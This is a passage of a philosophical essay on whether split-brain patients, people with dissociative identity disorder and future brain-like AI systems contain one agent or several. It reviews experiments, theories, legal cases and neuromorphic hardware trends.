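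Patients with partial cuts show a similar pattern in what they can do. Gazzaniga and Freedman (1973) studied people whose surgeons had cut the back of the callosum. These patients could not combine what they saw on the left with what they saw on the right, but they could combine what they felt with both hands, and could match what each hand felt with what they saw on that hand's side. So touch was linked to both halves of sight, but the halves were not linked to each other. This is roughly what partial unity would lead us to expect, although matching objects is not the same as feeling two experiences together.

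Lockwood's model is awkward because it breaks the usual way of counting subjects, which is to put two experiences in the same group whenever someone feels them together. This rule sorts experiences into separate groups only if being felt together is transitive, meaning that if A is felt with C, and C with B, then A is felt with B. Sharing a birthday is transitive, so it divides a school into separate groups, but living next door is not, so it cannot divide a street into separate groups of neighbours.

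Apply the rule to the three experiences:

1. The patient feels A together with C, so A and C belong to the same subject.
2. She feels C together with B, so C and B belong to the same subject.
3. If each experience belongs to just one subject, A and B must then belong to the same subject.
4. She does not feel A together with B, so according to the rule they belong to different subjects.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so at least one step must be false. We could say that a single subject can have experiences she doesn't feel together, which leaves one subject, or that C belongs to two subjects at once, which gives two overlapping subjects. Both options keep Lockwood's description of the experiences.

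Someone who defends two separate streams can instead deny that C is a single experience and say that each hemisphere has its own embarrassment, and that the two are alike. Bayne argues that one subject cannot have two identical experiences at the same time. If she had two identical visual experiences and heard a sound together with only one of them, she couldn't tell which one it was, although experiencing two things together is supposed to make a difference that she can notice. This is a reasonable objection to duplicates in one subject, but it doesn't affect Schechter, because if R and L are different subjects, each can have its own embarrassment, just as two people can be embarrassed by the same joke.

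Bayne replies to Lockwood that partial unity may be impossible. He finds it hard to understand even the claim that there is something it is like to have experience A with C, and C with B, but not A with B. His objection goes beyond our inability to imagine such a case. We can't imagine how a bat experiences echoes either, but we can at least understand the claim that there is something it is like to be a bat. Lockwood himself had doubts about whether his model made sense.

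Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole*, answer that the request to imagine a partly unified experience contradicts itself. When we imagine the patient's experience, we try to fit experiences A, B and C into one act of imagination, which unifies whatever we imagine. Nobody expects to imagine the taste of one person's tea and the sound of another person's piano as one experience. A creature with partly separate arms might be able to remember a partly unified experience in a partly unified way. This reply weakens the objection but gives no positive evidence that partial unity occurs in anyone.

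### Does there have to be a number?

Derek Parfit agreed with Nagel that there is no definite number of minds in a split brain, and the paper *Split Brains* compares their reasons. Nagel found this conclusion troubling, but Parfit thought it should stop troubling us once we gave up a mistaken idea of what a person is. He held that a person consists only of a body, a brain and a series of connected thoughts and experiences, just as a club consists only of its members and what they do together. On this view, once we know which experiences occur together and what each one influences, the question of how many people there are is only about how to describe those facts.

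Parfit imagined a student who can divide his mind at will. In a physics exam he works on a problem in two ways at once, one in each hemisphere, then reunites his mind and writes out the better answer. While he is divided, neither stream of consciousness includes the other. We know everything that happened, so it would be strange to insist that we still don't know whether a second person sat part of the exam.

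The example is less clear if the division lasts, because two streams that stayed apart for years might develop different plans, whereas a student who reunites his mind after ten minutes has one plan throughout. *Split Brains* also argues that Parfit's preferred view of persons does not by itself determine how many persons survive the operation. One can accept that a person is just a body and a series of connected experiences and still think the connections in a split brain form two clusters.

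Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that definite counts of subjects may be an accident of how animals like us usually develop. They use a case from the philosopher Luke Roelofs in which someone joins two conscious brains, one nerve connection at a time, until they form a single subject. Unless one denies that there were two subjects at the start or one at the end, the number must change somewhere along the way. It would be surprising if it jumped at one particular connection, since adding a single connection makes almost no difference to anything else. Integrated information theory implies such a jump, which Schwitzgebel and Nelson count against the theory.

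They describe the gradual change with two imaginary cases. In the first, two alien brains share one faint experience, the hum of a distant motor, and each have a million others of their own. This looks like two subjects with a small overlap. In the second, the brains share a million experiences, and only those of a green dot and a red dot are not shared. This looks like one slightly divided subject. If the brains gradually fuse, the first case turns into the second, and in the middle neither "one" nor "two" is clearly right. They add that the count need not be close to one or two. A machine with one central computer and 200 robot bodies might be indeterminate between one subject and 201, depending on how closely its parts were linked.

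This argument is more persuasive for agents than for subjects of experience. Many people feel that there either is or is not something it is like to be someone, but hardly anyone feels that way about independent choice or separate goals, which clearly come in degrees. Schwitzgebel and Nelson say that their view is easier to defend if the definition of a subject includes values, personality and unconscious processes, as a definition of an agent would.

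Schechter places split-brain patients at various points between one thinker and two, but she is wary of leaving the number unsettled. People who refuse to give a number may still picture the patient as one mind or as two, and let that picture influence how they interpret the experiments. She would rather choose openly and admit that the choice may be wrong. She also rejects the idea that the patient is one mind that is slow to reach some of its contents. In her view, the information that the speaking patient slowly works out is already fully available to another thinker.

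Salisbury suggests that counting minds is a tool for understanding a patient, and that different counts may suit different purposes. Counting two minds helps to predict which object the left hand will choose. A surgeon who needs consent for another operation has one patient to ask. This need not be an excuse to stop investigating, because whether counting two gives better predictions depends on what the left hand does.

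Philosophers have since asked the same question about other animals and about persons. *Counting subjects* (Gottlieb and Fischer, 2024) examines the usual assumption that each animal contains just one conscious individual. An octopus, whose arms work partly independently of its head, is a popular test case. An earlier paper by Schwitzgebel and Nelson, *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, questions whether persons are always separate and countable, as Schechter's account of one person with two minds assumes.

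### What evidence from patients can decide

Bayne and Schechter disagree about the number of agents, but both co-wrote the 2020 review by de Haan and colleagues, which leaves the question open and allows for an answer between one and two.

Given the evidence since 2017, it looks unlikely that one answer fits all patients. The Amsterdam results fit poorly with two separate thinkers and better with Bayne's account, Lockwood's account or a single divided mind. Miller's results support Schechter's count, at least for recently operated patients with complete cuts, while BT still seems to have one mind. If patients with different connections differ this much, unity is probably a matter of degree, although each patient could still have a definite number of minds.

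Some of the accounts also make predictions that nobody has fully tested. If Bayne is right, a patient who sees two different shapes for a tenth of a second, one on each side, should usually be able to report only one. A patient with two thinkers should be able to report both, perhaps by naming one and drawing the other with the left hand. Teng and Sperry's results favour Bayne, but they come from six patients tested with letters and digits about fifty years ago. The test is worth repeating on the Bielefeld patients, with different ways of answering. We would learn more about agency from the silent-choice experiment.

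Experiments of this kind could not settle some other disagreements. Puccetti thought that everyone has two minds even before surgery. If so, an intact callosum would share so much information between them that they would behave like one. A patient's answers also could not show whether embarrassment that reaches both hemispheres is one experience or two similar ones, because she would blush and say the same things either way.

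## Are dissociative identities separate agents?

Split-brain patients speak as one person, though researchers suggest that there may be two. Patients with dissociative identity disorder (DID) themselves report several identities, often with their own names, ages and tastes, although neither surgery nor a stroke has divided their brains.

### What the diagnosis requires

The Stanford psychiatrist David Spiegel lists the criteria from DSM-5-TR, the American diagnostic manual, in *Dissociative Identity Disorder*. The patient has two or more identities, with a marked break in her sense of self and of control over her actions. Her memory of everyday events, personal information or traumas has gaps that go beyond normal forgetting. These symptoms distress her or interfere with her life. The clinician must also rule out other causes, such as another disorder, alcohol, an accepted religious practice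 or, in a child, an imaginary friend.

The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, puts more weight on control. Its criteria, reproduced in Find-A-Code's *6B64 Dissociative identity disorder*, require at least two identities that repeatedly "take executive control" of the person's consciousness and behaviour, for instance at work, as a parent or under threat. Memory gaps are typical but not required. ICD-11 also has a milder diagnosis, partial DID, in which one identity runs daily life and others intrude on it. According to World Of Taxonomy, the intrusions can be thoughts, feelings, perceptions or movements, and the person usually finds them unpleasant. An intruding movement sounds very like an alien hand, but the diagnosis doesn't require evidence of brain damage.

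The term "executive control" suggests that each identity is an agent, but a diagnosis can't establish this, because it depends mostly on what patients say. Roepke, Priebe and colleagues point out in *Dissociative Identity Disorder and Partial Dissociative Identity Disorder* (2026) that all the current interviews and questionnaires accept the person's own account of having several identities, without requiring the clinician or anyone else to see a change from one to another.

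Patients also describe their identities differently in different settings. In what Spiegel calls the possession form, the new identity seems to come from outside, often as a spirit, a demon or a dead relative. Doctors don't take a patient's word that a demon is present, and they have the same reason to be careful when a patient reports a second person.

### Trauma or suggestion?

Researchers disagree about where the identities come from. The trauma account goes back to the French psychologist Pierre Janet, who thought people cope with unbearable experiences by splitting them off from the rest of the mind. In Spiegel's version, children build a unified identity out of many experiences rather than being born with one. A badly mistreated child may keep some memories and feelings apart, and may learn to escape by "going away" in her mind. Parts that would normally have blended then stay separate.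 Spiegel says more than 70% of patients, and in some studies all of them, have a history of severe childhood abuse or neglect.

On the sociocognitive account, people who are already unwell and unusually suggestible learn to sort their symptoms into characters. They may learn this from a therapist, films or other patients. The psychologist Nicholas Spanos described the role as a few simple rules, which Reinders, Willemsen and colleagues (2012) quote in *Fact or Factitious?* in order to dispute them. The patient behaves as if several people live in her body, acts as if the one now speaking doesn't know about the others, and becomes someone else when the therapist gives a signal. Spanos thought that anyone who followed these rules would show the classic symptoms without learning them one by one.

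Several facts fit the sociocognitive account better. Roepke and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that estimated that 1.3% of the general population has DID, which would mean more than a million people in Germany. Yet in 2023 the German psychiatric and psychosomatic departments that use a common billing system recorded only 381 cases with DID as the main diagnosis. Either doctors miss nearly everyone with DID or the surveys count many people without it. Patients usually date their first symptoms to early childhood, but the same departments recorded no case in anyone under 15. *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* notes that no study has followed people forward in time to see how the disorder develops.

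Defenders of the trauma account reply that patients hide their symptoms, as Spiegel also reports. This is plausible for a disorder that people associate with abuse and shame. But hidden symptoms would look much the same to an observer as symptoms that appear only during therapy, so the shortage of early cases can't settle the matter.

Research has linked dissociative symptoms to both trauma and suggestibility, so the two accounts are compatible. Roepke and colleagues describe a newer approach by Steven Jay Lynn and colleagues (2022), which combines them and treats the symptoms as malfunctions of normally useful processes. For example, a frightened child might learn to detach herself from what is happening, and years later a therapist or a television drama might give her the idea that the detached part is another person.

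Whether dissociative identities come from trauma or from a therapist's suggestion doesn't settle how many agents there are. Trauma might leave a single person with violent changes of mood, and a therapist's suggestion might in principle produce a second agent, if the character it created kept pursuing lasting aims unprompted.

### What one identity knows about another

In her doctoral thesis, *Apparent Amnesia*, Rafaële Huntjens (2003) reports that 95 to 100% of patients describe blank spells while another identity was in control. If the identities really had separate memories, each would act on its own information, which is half of what makes something an agent.

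Early support for the idea that identities have separate memories came from single patients. In 1995 Richard Bryant described a 31-year-old woman whose adult identity reported no memories of abuse, while her nine-year-old identity reported the abuse but nothing from recent years. Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012) point out in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder* that someone who doesn't mention a memory may still be able to recall it.

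Huntjens had already tried to separate the two with word lists. Patients learned one list, switched to an identity that claimed to know nothing about it, and learned a second list with words from the same categories. When asked to recall the second list, they included words from the first. Two hours later, the supposedly amnesic identity also recognised words from the first list. A similar study used negative words, in case the amnesia affected only painful material, and found that those also transferred between identities.

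Words on a list mean little to people, however, and the diagnosis is about forgetting one's own life. The 2012 study therefore used facts from the patients' lives, in a test that doesn't depend on what people are willing to say. Eleven women with DID each chose one identity that remembered a traumatic past and one that didn't. Both identities answered 20 questions about things like their best friends' names, favourite food and favourite band. Two weeks later, the amnesic identity learned three new words at a computer, then had to press "yes" for those words and "no" for everything else, within 0.8 seconds.

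Most of the words that needed a "no" were irrelevant, but some came from the amnesic identity's own answers and some from the other identity's. People are a little slower to say "no" to a word that matters to them, just as they notice their own name across a noisy room. So if the amnesic identity had no information about the other's answers, it should have rejected those words as quickly as the irrelevant ones.

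Two patients dropped out of the analysis, one because she found switching on demand too strenuous and one because she did not report amnesia for the other identity's answers. The researchers compared the remaining nine with 27 healthy women and with 23 amateur actresses who had each invented two identities and were trying to hide what one of them knew. Average times in thousandths of a second were:

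| Group | Irrelevant words | Own words | Other identity's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DID patients | 462 | 491 | 487 |
| Healthy women | 449 | 480 | 452 (a second set of irrelevant words) |
| Actresses | 471 | 525 | 497 |

The patients responded about 26 milliseconds more slowly to the other identity's words than to irrelevant ones, and almost as slowly as to their own. But on a scale of personal relevance from 1 to 9, they rated their own words 7.6 on average and the other identity's only 3.7.

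The study had only nine patients, and their delay for their own words, which was meant to show that the test worked, was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), though it clearly was in the other two groups. The actresses showed the same 26-millisecond delay as the patients, so the test cannot distinguish a patient who sincerely believes she has forgotten from someone who is pretending. The result is better evidence that the information was available somewhere in the patient than evidence about her honesty.

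### Remembering being somebody else

A favourite food is a fact about a person, and people can know a fact about an event without remembering it. Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, tested memory for experiences. In their first study, one identity (A) heard a story about either browsing the internet at home or walking in a park, and repeated each sentence in the first person, so that "you are in your house" became "I am in my house". The patient then switched to identity B, who heard and repeated the other story in the same way. About 45 minutes later, A was asked to recall both stories and then judge whether given sentences came from either one.

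The comparison groups show what each possible result would look like. Some healthy people heard both stories, others heard only one, and actors heard both while pretending to have two identities with no shared memory. The table gives the proportion of each story people recalled unaided and the proportion of its sentences they recognised.

| Group | Recalled, first story | Recalled, second story | Recognised, first story | Recognised, second story |
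|---|---|---|---|---|
| DID patients (12) | 20% | 8% | 67% | 35% |
| Actors (14) | 39% | 0% | 83% | 1% |
| Heard only the first story (21) | 53% | 0% | 86% | 2% |
| Heard both stories (20) | 42% | 56% | 84% | 88% |

The patients recognised 35% of the second story. They should have recognised about 2%, like the people who had never heard it, if no information had passed from B to A, and close to 88% if it had passed freely. They hardly ever claimed to recognise a sentence that was in neither story, so they weren't just guessing.

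A second study tested the patients' memory for things they had done instead of stories. Identity A did tasks such as putting a mobile phone by a pot plant and colouring in shapes, while identity B did others, such as tracing a dog and filling cups with water. The patients recognised 79% of A's tasks and 38% of B's. People who had done only A's tasks mistakenly recognised 10% of B's.

Marsh and colleagues suggest that the amnesia may be "more of a perceived than actual memory impairment". Their results only partly support this, since the patients recognised far less of B's experiences than people who had done everything as themselves. But the test asked patients directly what they recognised, and a patient who believed that an event had happened to someone else might well have answered "no" to a sentence that seemed familiar. Reaction times, which Huntjens's study used, are harder to control,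 so the two methods may have detected the same transfer of memory between identities but measured different amounts of it.

Averages may also hide big differences between patients. *Correction* (Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues, 2026) doubled the published standard deviation for patients' recognition of B's story, from 18 to 36 percentage points. The average was 35%, so a spread this wide suggests that some patients recognised most of the story and others hardly any.

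The patients remembered even their own story less well than the other groups did, and they found both stories more upsetting, although the stories were about shopping websites and feeding ducks. General trouble with memory or concentration could therefore explain part of what looks like a barrier between identities.

A later experiment, *Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder resolved* (2024), added brain measurements and used words from the patients' own lives. Roepke and colleagues count it among the studies that did not objectively confirm the amnesia.

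All these experiments tested unusual patients, who could switch identities on request and were calm enough to work at a computer. Marsh's team had to leave out three people who could not switch and three in whom a third identity interfered. Patients who cannot control their switching may have stronger barriers between identities, or almost none.

### Is amnesia still real if the memories are there?

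Huntjens and colleagues think their patients sincerely believed they had no access to the memories, and proposed that the diagnostic manuals describe the amnesia as subjective. ICD-11 has since made amnesia optional, though Roepke and colleagues complain that nobody has explained the change in detail.

Subjective amnesia has real effects. A woman who finds clothes in her shopping bag that she doesn't remember buying, or who believes she can't remember yesterday's meeting, will worry, apologise and make excuses. The split-brain patient DDC made the opposite mistake when he felt sure he could compare two shapes but lacked the information to do it. In both cases, what a person feels able to remember or compare is a poor guide to what information the brain has.

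The more important question for counting agents is how widely the hidden information can be used. Information that slows a key press by 26 milliseconds may not be available for planning a day or keeping a promise. On Schechter's distinction between direct and indirect interaction, it would also matter whether one identity's beliefs combine directly with another's wishes. The word-list results are the best evidence that they might, because the supposedly amnesic identity produced the other's words. These results also make it hard to accept the strongest version of the claim, that each identity has a completely separate memory.

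### Brain scans of two identities

Simone Reinders and her colleagues have looked for brain differences between identities. They compared a neutral identity, which the patient uses in daily life and which tends not to treat the traumatic memories as its own, with a trauma-related identity, which does. Each identity listened to recordings describing neutral and traumatic memories. *Dissociation and Alterations in Brain Function and Structure* summarises two of their studies, from 2006 and 2014. Patients' heart rate and blood pressure were higher when they listened to the traumatic recording as the trauma-related identity than as the neutral one. The amygdala, which helps detect threats, and the insula, which registers the state of the body, were also more active, while parts of the parietal and cingulate cortex were less active.

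Sceptics proposed that suggestible people could produce these differences by playing a part. In the 2012 study, Reinders and colleagues therefore asked healthy women to act out both kinds of identity. Ten of the women were highly prone to fantasy and eight were not. Unlike the simulators in the memory studies, they were not chosen for their acting ability. The patients' results came from the team's earlier work with 11 people.

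The healthy women did not reproduce the patients' pattern of brain activity, and their bodies reacted differently. For example, the change in heart rate from one identity to the other differed between the patients and the women prone to fantasy (p = 0.002). The strongest evidence would be that the two identities responded differently to the traumatic recording in particular, and that this difference was larger in patients than in the healthy women. For heart rate, the p-values for this were 0.036 and 0.023 against the two comparison groups, and neither meets the stricter threshold of 0.0083 that the team set to account for its multiple measurements.

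Reinders and colleagues conclude that DID does not have a sociocultural origin, which goes further than their experiment allows. They showed that healthy volunteers following instructions don't match the patients. But the sociocognitive account is about people with psychiatric problems who may have practised a role for years with a therapist who believes in it, so healthy volunteers are a poor test of that account.

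The comparison group also differed from the patients in ways unrelated to identities. These women were mentally healthy and reported no history of trauma, while nearly all DID patients meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and many people with PTSD have a racing heart when they hear about their own trauma. *Dissociation and Alterations in Brain Function and Structure* notes that the findings resemble those in a form of PTSD in which some people react to reminders with alarm and others with numbness. The DID patients, however, showed both reactions. A better comparison group would be traumatised people without DID who are asked to recall their trauma first as vividly and then as distantly as they can.

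In 2019 Reinders and colleagues trained a computer program to tell structural brain scans of 32 women with DID from those of 43 healthy women. It correctly identified 72% of the patients and 74% of the healthy women, which is better than chance but not accurate enough for diagnosis. If 1.3% of people have DID and the program tested everybody, only about one in 28 of those it picked out would have it.

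The program also compared patients with healthy people, so it may have detected the effects of trauma. *Diagnostic difficulty in an adolescent with dissociative identity disorder* notes that the brain changes some researchers propose as markers of DID are found in PTSD too. In any case, a structural scan looks the same whichever identity is in control, so it could show that patients' brains are unusual without showing that they contain several agents. Similarly, Spiegel cites a finding that patients with more dissociative amnesia have a smaller CA1 region in the hippocampus. This might explain poor memory, but not why one identity would remember what another forgets.

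Much of this research relies on the same few patients. Roepke and colleagues found that many studies drew on samples of either 11 or 32 patients. A later editorial, *Biomarkers of dissociation* (Reinders, Young and Veltman, 2023), describes research on the biology of dissociation as limited.

Even if everyone accepted the scans, they would show only that a patient's brain works differently in two states, as anyone's brain does during terror and during reading. To show that the states are separate agents, researchers would need evidence that each has its own lasting aims.

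### Persons, stories or states

The philosopher Stephen Braude came closest to treating identities as separate selves, in *First Person Plural* (1991). He called them distinct "apperceptive centres", meaning that each regards its experiences and memories as its own and the others' as somebody else's. On this view, a patient's "I" refers to different things at different times.

Braude still thought a patient was more than a collection of selves. He argued that some deeper unity must explain why the identities share a language and most of their skills, and why they tend to appear when they are useful. He also rejected the inference that a self that has split into parts must have consisted of those parts all along. Puccetti made much the same inference about the two hemispheres.

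Carol Rovane's *The Bounds of Agency* (1998) is more directly about agents. In it, a person is whatever is committed to reasoning as a unit, which includes making its beliefs consistent, ranking its aims and acting on the result. One human body could therefore contain several persons, if each reasoned this way for itself and treated the others as people to bargain with. By this standard, the number of persons depends on how the identities reason and plan. Their voices and scans could not settle the number, and few of the experiments above tested their reasoning or planning.

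In *Speaking for Our Selves* (1989), Daniel Dennett and Nicholas Humphrey offered a different account, in which nobody has a self in the sense of a small controller inside the brain. They thought that the brain's many processes together produce a story about what the body does, and that the self is the character in that story. Dennett compared the self to a centre of gravity, which helps explain how an object will behave but isn't one of the object's parts. Normally one story becomes dominant in childhood, but a child under extreme pressure might develop several, each about a different character.

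This makes multiple selves less mysterious, because a brain that can tell one story can presumably tell several. But Dennett and Humphrey did not think every patient who reported several selves had them. In genuine cases, they expected, among other things, that one self's access to another's memories would generally be as indirect and patchy as one person's access to someone else's, and that the splitting would generally have begun before therapy. The memory experiments make the first expectation doubtful, at least for the patients Huntjens tested. Evidence from early childhood, which could confirm the second, is almost entirely missing.

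Their account also allows the number of stories a patient tells about herself to differ from the number of agents, just as one novelist can write as several narrators. If one set of aims determines which story she tells, she is one agent with several descriptions of herself.

The third reading does not involve extra selves. In 2001 Harald Merckelbach and colleagues favored the view that the identities are metaphors for emotional states rather than real entities. A patient may remember her father's violence in an angry state and avoid thinking about it in a calm one. Most people have milder versions of this. They remember old quarrels more easily when they're angry, and may make promises at a party that seem absurd the next morning. In DID, the states would be more extreme and have names. According to Roepke and colleagues, schema therapy, which was developed for personality disorders, interprets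 the identities as modes that a single patient goes in and out of.

This reading fits the memory results well, because moods make memories harder to recall without making them inaccessible. It fits less well with reports from patients who say they have experienced another identity as a separate person who argues with them, sometimes for decades.

### What people with DID say

The China scholar Robert Oxnam, a former president of the Asia Society, described his own case in *A Fractured Mind* (2005). He reported 11 identities, which therapy reduced to three that cooperate. He wrote parts of the book in their voices.

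Others describe something less like a set of separate characters. Spiegel says that many patients feel like observers of their own speech and actions, as if watching a film they can't control. They may hear a voice criticising them, or feel that someone else wants to cry with their eyes. These patients report losing control, but they don't necessarily encounter whoever has taken it.

People with DID also disagree about whether they want their identities integrated into one. Spiegel regards integration as the best outcome of treatment, but adds that some patients cannot or will not aim for it, and that therapists then help the identities work together. Some people who call themselves "plural" see integration as the loss of companions, or even as a kind of death. This objection would be serious if the identities were separate agents with their own plans.

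Therapists face the same question. Spiegel describes therapists who talk to the identities directly and negotiate their unification. Roepke and colleagues advise against anything that develops the identities further, because it may strengthen the patient's belief that she is several people. They recommend taking her experience seriously while helping her build one coherent sense of herself. Neither approach has good evidence, since Roepke and colleagues report that a 2020 Cochrane review found no trials of any specific treatment for DID. In a 2025 trial, an online programme improved participants' PTSD symptoms and control of their emotions but not their dissociation, and only some of the participants had DID.

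### Who committed the crime?

Courts have had to decide how to treat identities. In 1977 police in Ohio arrested Billy Milligan for rape, and in 1978 a court found him not guilty by reason of insanity after psychiatrists testified that other identities had been in control. In *State v. Grimsley* in 1982, an Ohio appeals court took a stricter view of a woman who said that another identity, Jennifer, had been driving while drunk. The court ruled that only one person was driving and only one was accused, so her responsibility depended on whether whoever was in control was conscious and acting voluntarily.

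A federal appeals court took a third approach in *United States v. Denny-Shaffer* (1993). The defendant had abducted a newborn, and the evidence suggested that her dominant identity had not known about the crime or taken part in it. The court held that a jury should have been allowed to consider an insanity defence on that basis. So a defendant's guilt may depend on the identity that committed the act, on the dominant identity, or on neither alone.

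In *Jekyll on Trial* (1997), written with Stephen Behnke, Elyn Saks argued that people with dissociative identity disorder should generally not be held responsible for a crime unless all their identities went along with it. If the identities are separate people, prison punishes the innocent along with the guilty. Saks thought the same conclusion followed if they were parts of one deeply divided person. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke disagreed in 2000. They argued that the identities are not separate persons, and that courts should apply the usual insanity test to the defendant in the state she was in when she acted. On this view, she would be responsible if she understood what she was doing and that it was wrong.

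The memory experiments weaken one common defence. A defendant who says "I don't remember doing it, so it wasn't me" may have more access to the event than she thinks. Forgetting an act, for example because of drinking, isn't usually an excuse anyway. But the experiments don't show whether she could have stopped the act at the time, which is closer to the legal question. Defendants also have an obvious reason to fake DID. *Diagnostic difficulty in an adolescent with dissociative identity disorder* reports that faking may account for as many as 17% of cases in forensic settings and 7% in psychiatric institutions. In Marsh's experiment, all four actors who took a standard diagnostic interview for DID were classified as having it.

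### Applying the five tests

Dissociative identities share more information than they report, which weakens the case that they are separate agents. They may not share everything, and the amount probably varies between patients.

Separate goals are a more promising sign of separate agents, since patients' preferences for food, clothes or company can change suddenly and then change back. The patients in Huntjens's study rated the other identity's favourite things as not very relevant to themselves, even though they could apparently recognise those things. Similarly, the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan had different likes and dislikes, although one could taste ketchup that the other ate. But the actresses gave similar ratings to the patients, so people can produce this result by answering as a character.

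An earlier experiment, which Huntjens and colleagues summarise in the 2012 paper, measured the identities' likes and dislikes more directly. The researchers repeatedly paired neutral words with something pleasant or unpleasant, so that people came to like or dislike the words. After a switch, the supposedly amnesic identity showed the same new likes and dislikes on a priming test, which infers them from how quickly people respond. If each identity had its own system for evaluating things, as MacKay's definition of a second agent requires, a new dislike in one should not have appeared in the other. But the words mattered little to either identity, so the identities might still have separate systems that differ over a career or a marriage.

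None of these studies tested whether the identities choose independently. De Haan's silent-choice experiment would be difficult to adapt because it records two choices at once, whereas dissociative identities mostly take turns. Researchers could instead ask each identity to make the same real decisions, such as how much of a payment to save, on several days and given the same facts. If the choices depended on the identity and not on the day's mood, that would be some evidence for separate aims. An actor could fake this for a week but would find it hard to keep up for years.

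Patients describe identities that clearly oppose each other. Spiegel gives the example of an angry identity that suddenly yells at the boss. Identities also do things that no alien hand has ever done, such as shopping or travelling across town, which take planning and can't be released habits. But complicated behaviour shows only that some agent is acting, and the patient is already an agent. An alien hand's movements may have no intention behind them, whereas actions in DID obviously do, so the question is whether the intention belongs to somebody else.

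The identities pass the remaining test, self-conception, more clearly than any other case in which there may be several agents in one brain. However, suggestion could produce a pass on this test more easily than on the others, and this test matters least for counting agents.

One agent with sharply different states seems the most likely description of most patients. Some may come closer to two agents, especially those who recognised almost nothing from the other identity, but no published experiment shows one identity pursuing lasting aims of its own against the others.

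### Conflict without a cut

A well-documented conflict between dissociative identities would, in one respect, be stronger evidence for two agents than a conflict between a split-brain patient's hands. When P.S.'s left hand chose a shovel and he didn't know why, it was because his severed callosum had kept the relevant information from his speaking hemisphere. In DID the callosum is intact, and experiments suggest that much of the information is available to every identity. So if two identities want opposite things, missing information is a less likely explanation than it is in a split-brain patient, and a real difference in motives is a more likely one.

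In another respect, the case for separate agents would be weaker than in split brains, because the identities usually appear at different times. Two identities that give different answers on Monday and Tuesday might be one agent that has changed its mind, which can't explain two hemispheres giving different answers at the same moment. A man who joins a gym in January and cancels in March has also undone his own plan, and we still count him as one agent.

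Researchers also have nothing to check a DID patient's account against, whereas after a callosotomy they have scans and tests with flashed pictures. The experimenter has to ask the patient to switch identities and then take her word that she has.

Split-brain patients can show whether losing connections is enough to divide an agent, while DID can show whether an agent can divide with every connection intact, much as MacKay thought a single computer could run two independent chess players. If the identities turned out to be separate agents, intact connections would not guarantee unity of agency. If they are states of one agent, as seems more likely, they tell us little about what happens when connections fail, but they show how much one agent's behaviour, feelings and picture of itself can vary without any loss of connections.

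## Could a brain-like AI come apart as it grows or is divided?

Engineers could cut an artificial brain in many more places than surgeons can cut a human one. They could also make it ten times bigger, run it much faster than a human brain, spread it over several buildings, or give its two halves different reward signals. An artificial brain might therefore lose its unity in ways that no patient's brain has. It might also be easier to keep unified, because engineers can copy and overwrite its contents.

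### Three kinds of brain-like AI

The most literal kind of brain-like AI is whole-brain emulation. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

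This difference matters for counting agents. If an emulation reproduces the causes of behaviour, whatever makes a human brain work as one agent should also make the emulation work as one, provided the engineers have copied it. A simulation that talks like one person may not be one agent, because its talk may have quite different causes.

Emulating a human brain is still a long way off. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for a roundworm with about 300 neurons and for fruit flies with about 140,000. Nobody has yet recorded every spike from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. In 2024 Lu and colleagues used 14,000 graphics processors to run a model on the scale of a human brain, but such models greatly simplify neurons.

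Most brain models also leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling by which substances such as dopamine affect mood and motivation. The reference designs that Zanichelli and colleagues use to estimate computing needs leave out long-term changes in synapses too, so an emulation built to those designs could not form new memories. It could not learn new values either, so the possibility that its halves would come to want different things becomes a serious concern only if engineers add learning.

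Neuromorphic chips imitate how brains work without copying any particular brain. Their artificial neurons typically send a signal only when they fire, while a conventional program updates every neuron at every step.

A third kind of system would generate motives the way the brain does. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, learns from experience. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has mostly innate circuits that supply rewards such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. An AI with this design would learn what to want from reward signals that engineers had specified. Donald MacKay's way of counting agents by their evaluators would be fairly easy to apply, because engineers would know how many reward systems they had built.

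### Thick links within chips, thin links between them

Existing neuromorphic machines are smaller than a human brain. Hala Point, which Intel introduced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons on 1,152 chips. It has 128 billion synapses, or about 110 per neuron, while a human neuron typically has thousands. According to New Electronics' *Intel builds world's largest neuromorphic system*, it has roughly as many neurons as an owl's brain, although Intel does not intend it for modelling brains.

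A Chinese machine called Darwin Monkey overtook it in 2025 and is probably still the largest of its kind. Live Science's *China's Darwin Monkey is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* reports that it has 960 chips with up to 2.35 million neurons each. Sify puts the total at more than 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses, close to the scale of a macaque's brain. The German company SpiNNcloud Systems has announced plans for a machine with up to 10 billion neurons, according to eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons*. Other engineers use living cells. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) describes a rack with about 16 million human neurons.

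The links in these machines differ greatly in capacity. New Electronics reports that Hala Point's processing cores can exchange 3.5 petabytes of data per second, but its chips can exchange only 5 terabytes per second with one another, a 700-fold difference. If a single artificial mind filled the machine, the chip boundaries would be the natural places for a partition, a division into parts that exchange much less information with each other than they do internally.

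The gap is likely to widen. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing power has roughly tripled every two years, while the capacity of links between chips has grown about 1.4-fold. If both trends continued for ten years, processing power would rise about 240-fold and link capacity about fivefold, so each unit of processing would have about one forty-fifth of the link capacity it has now.

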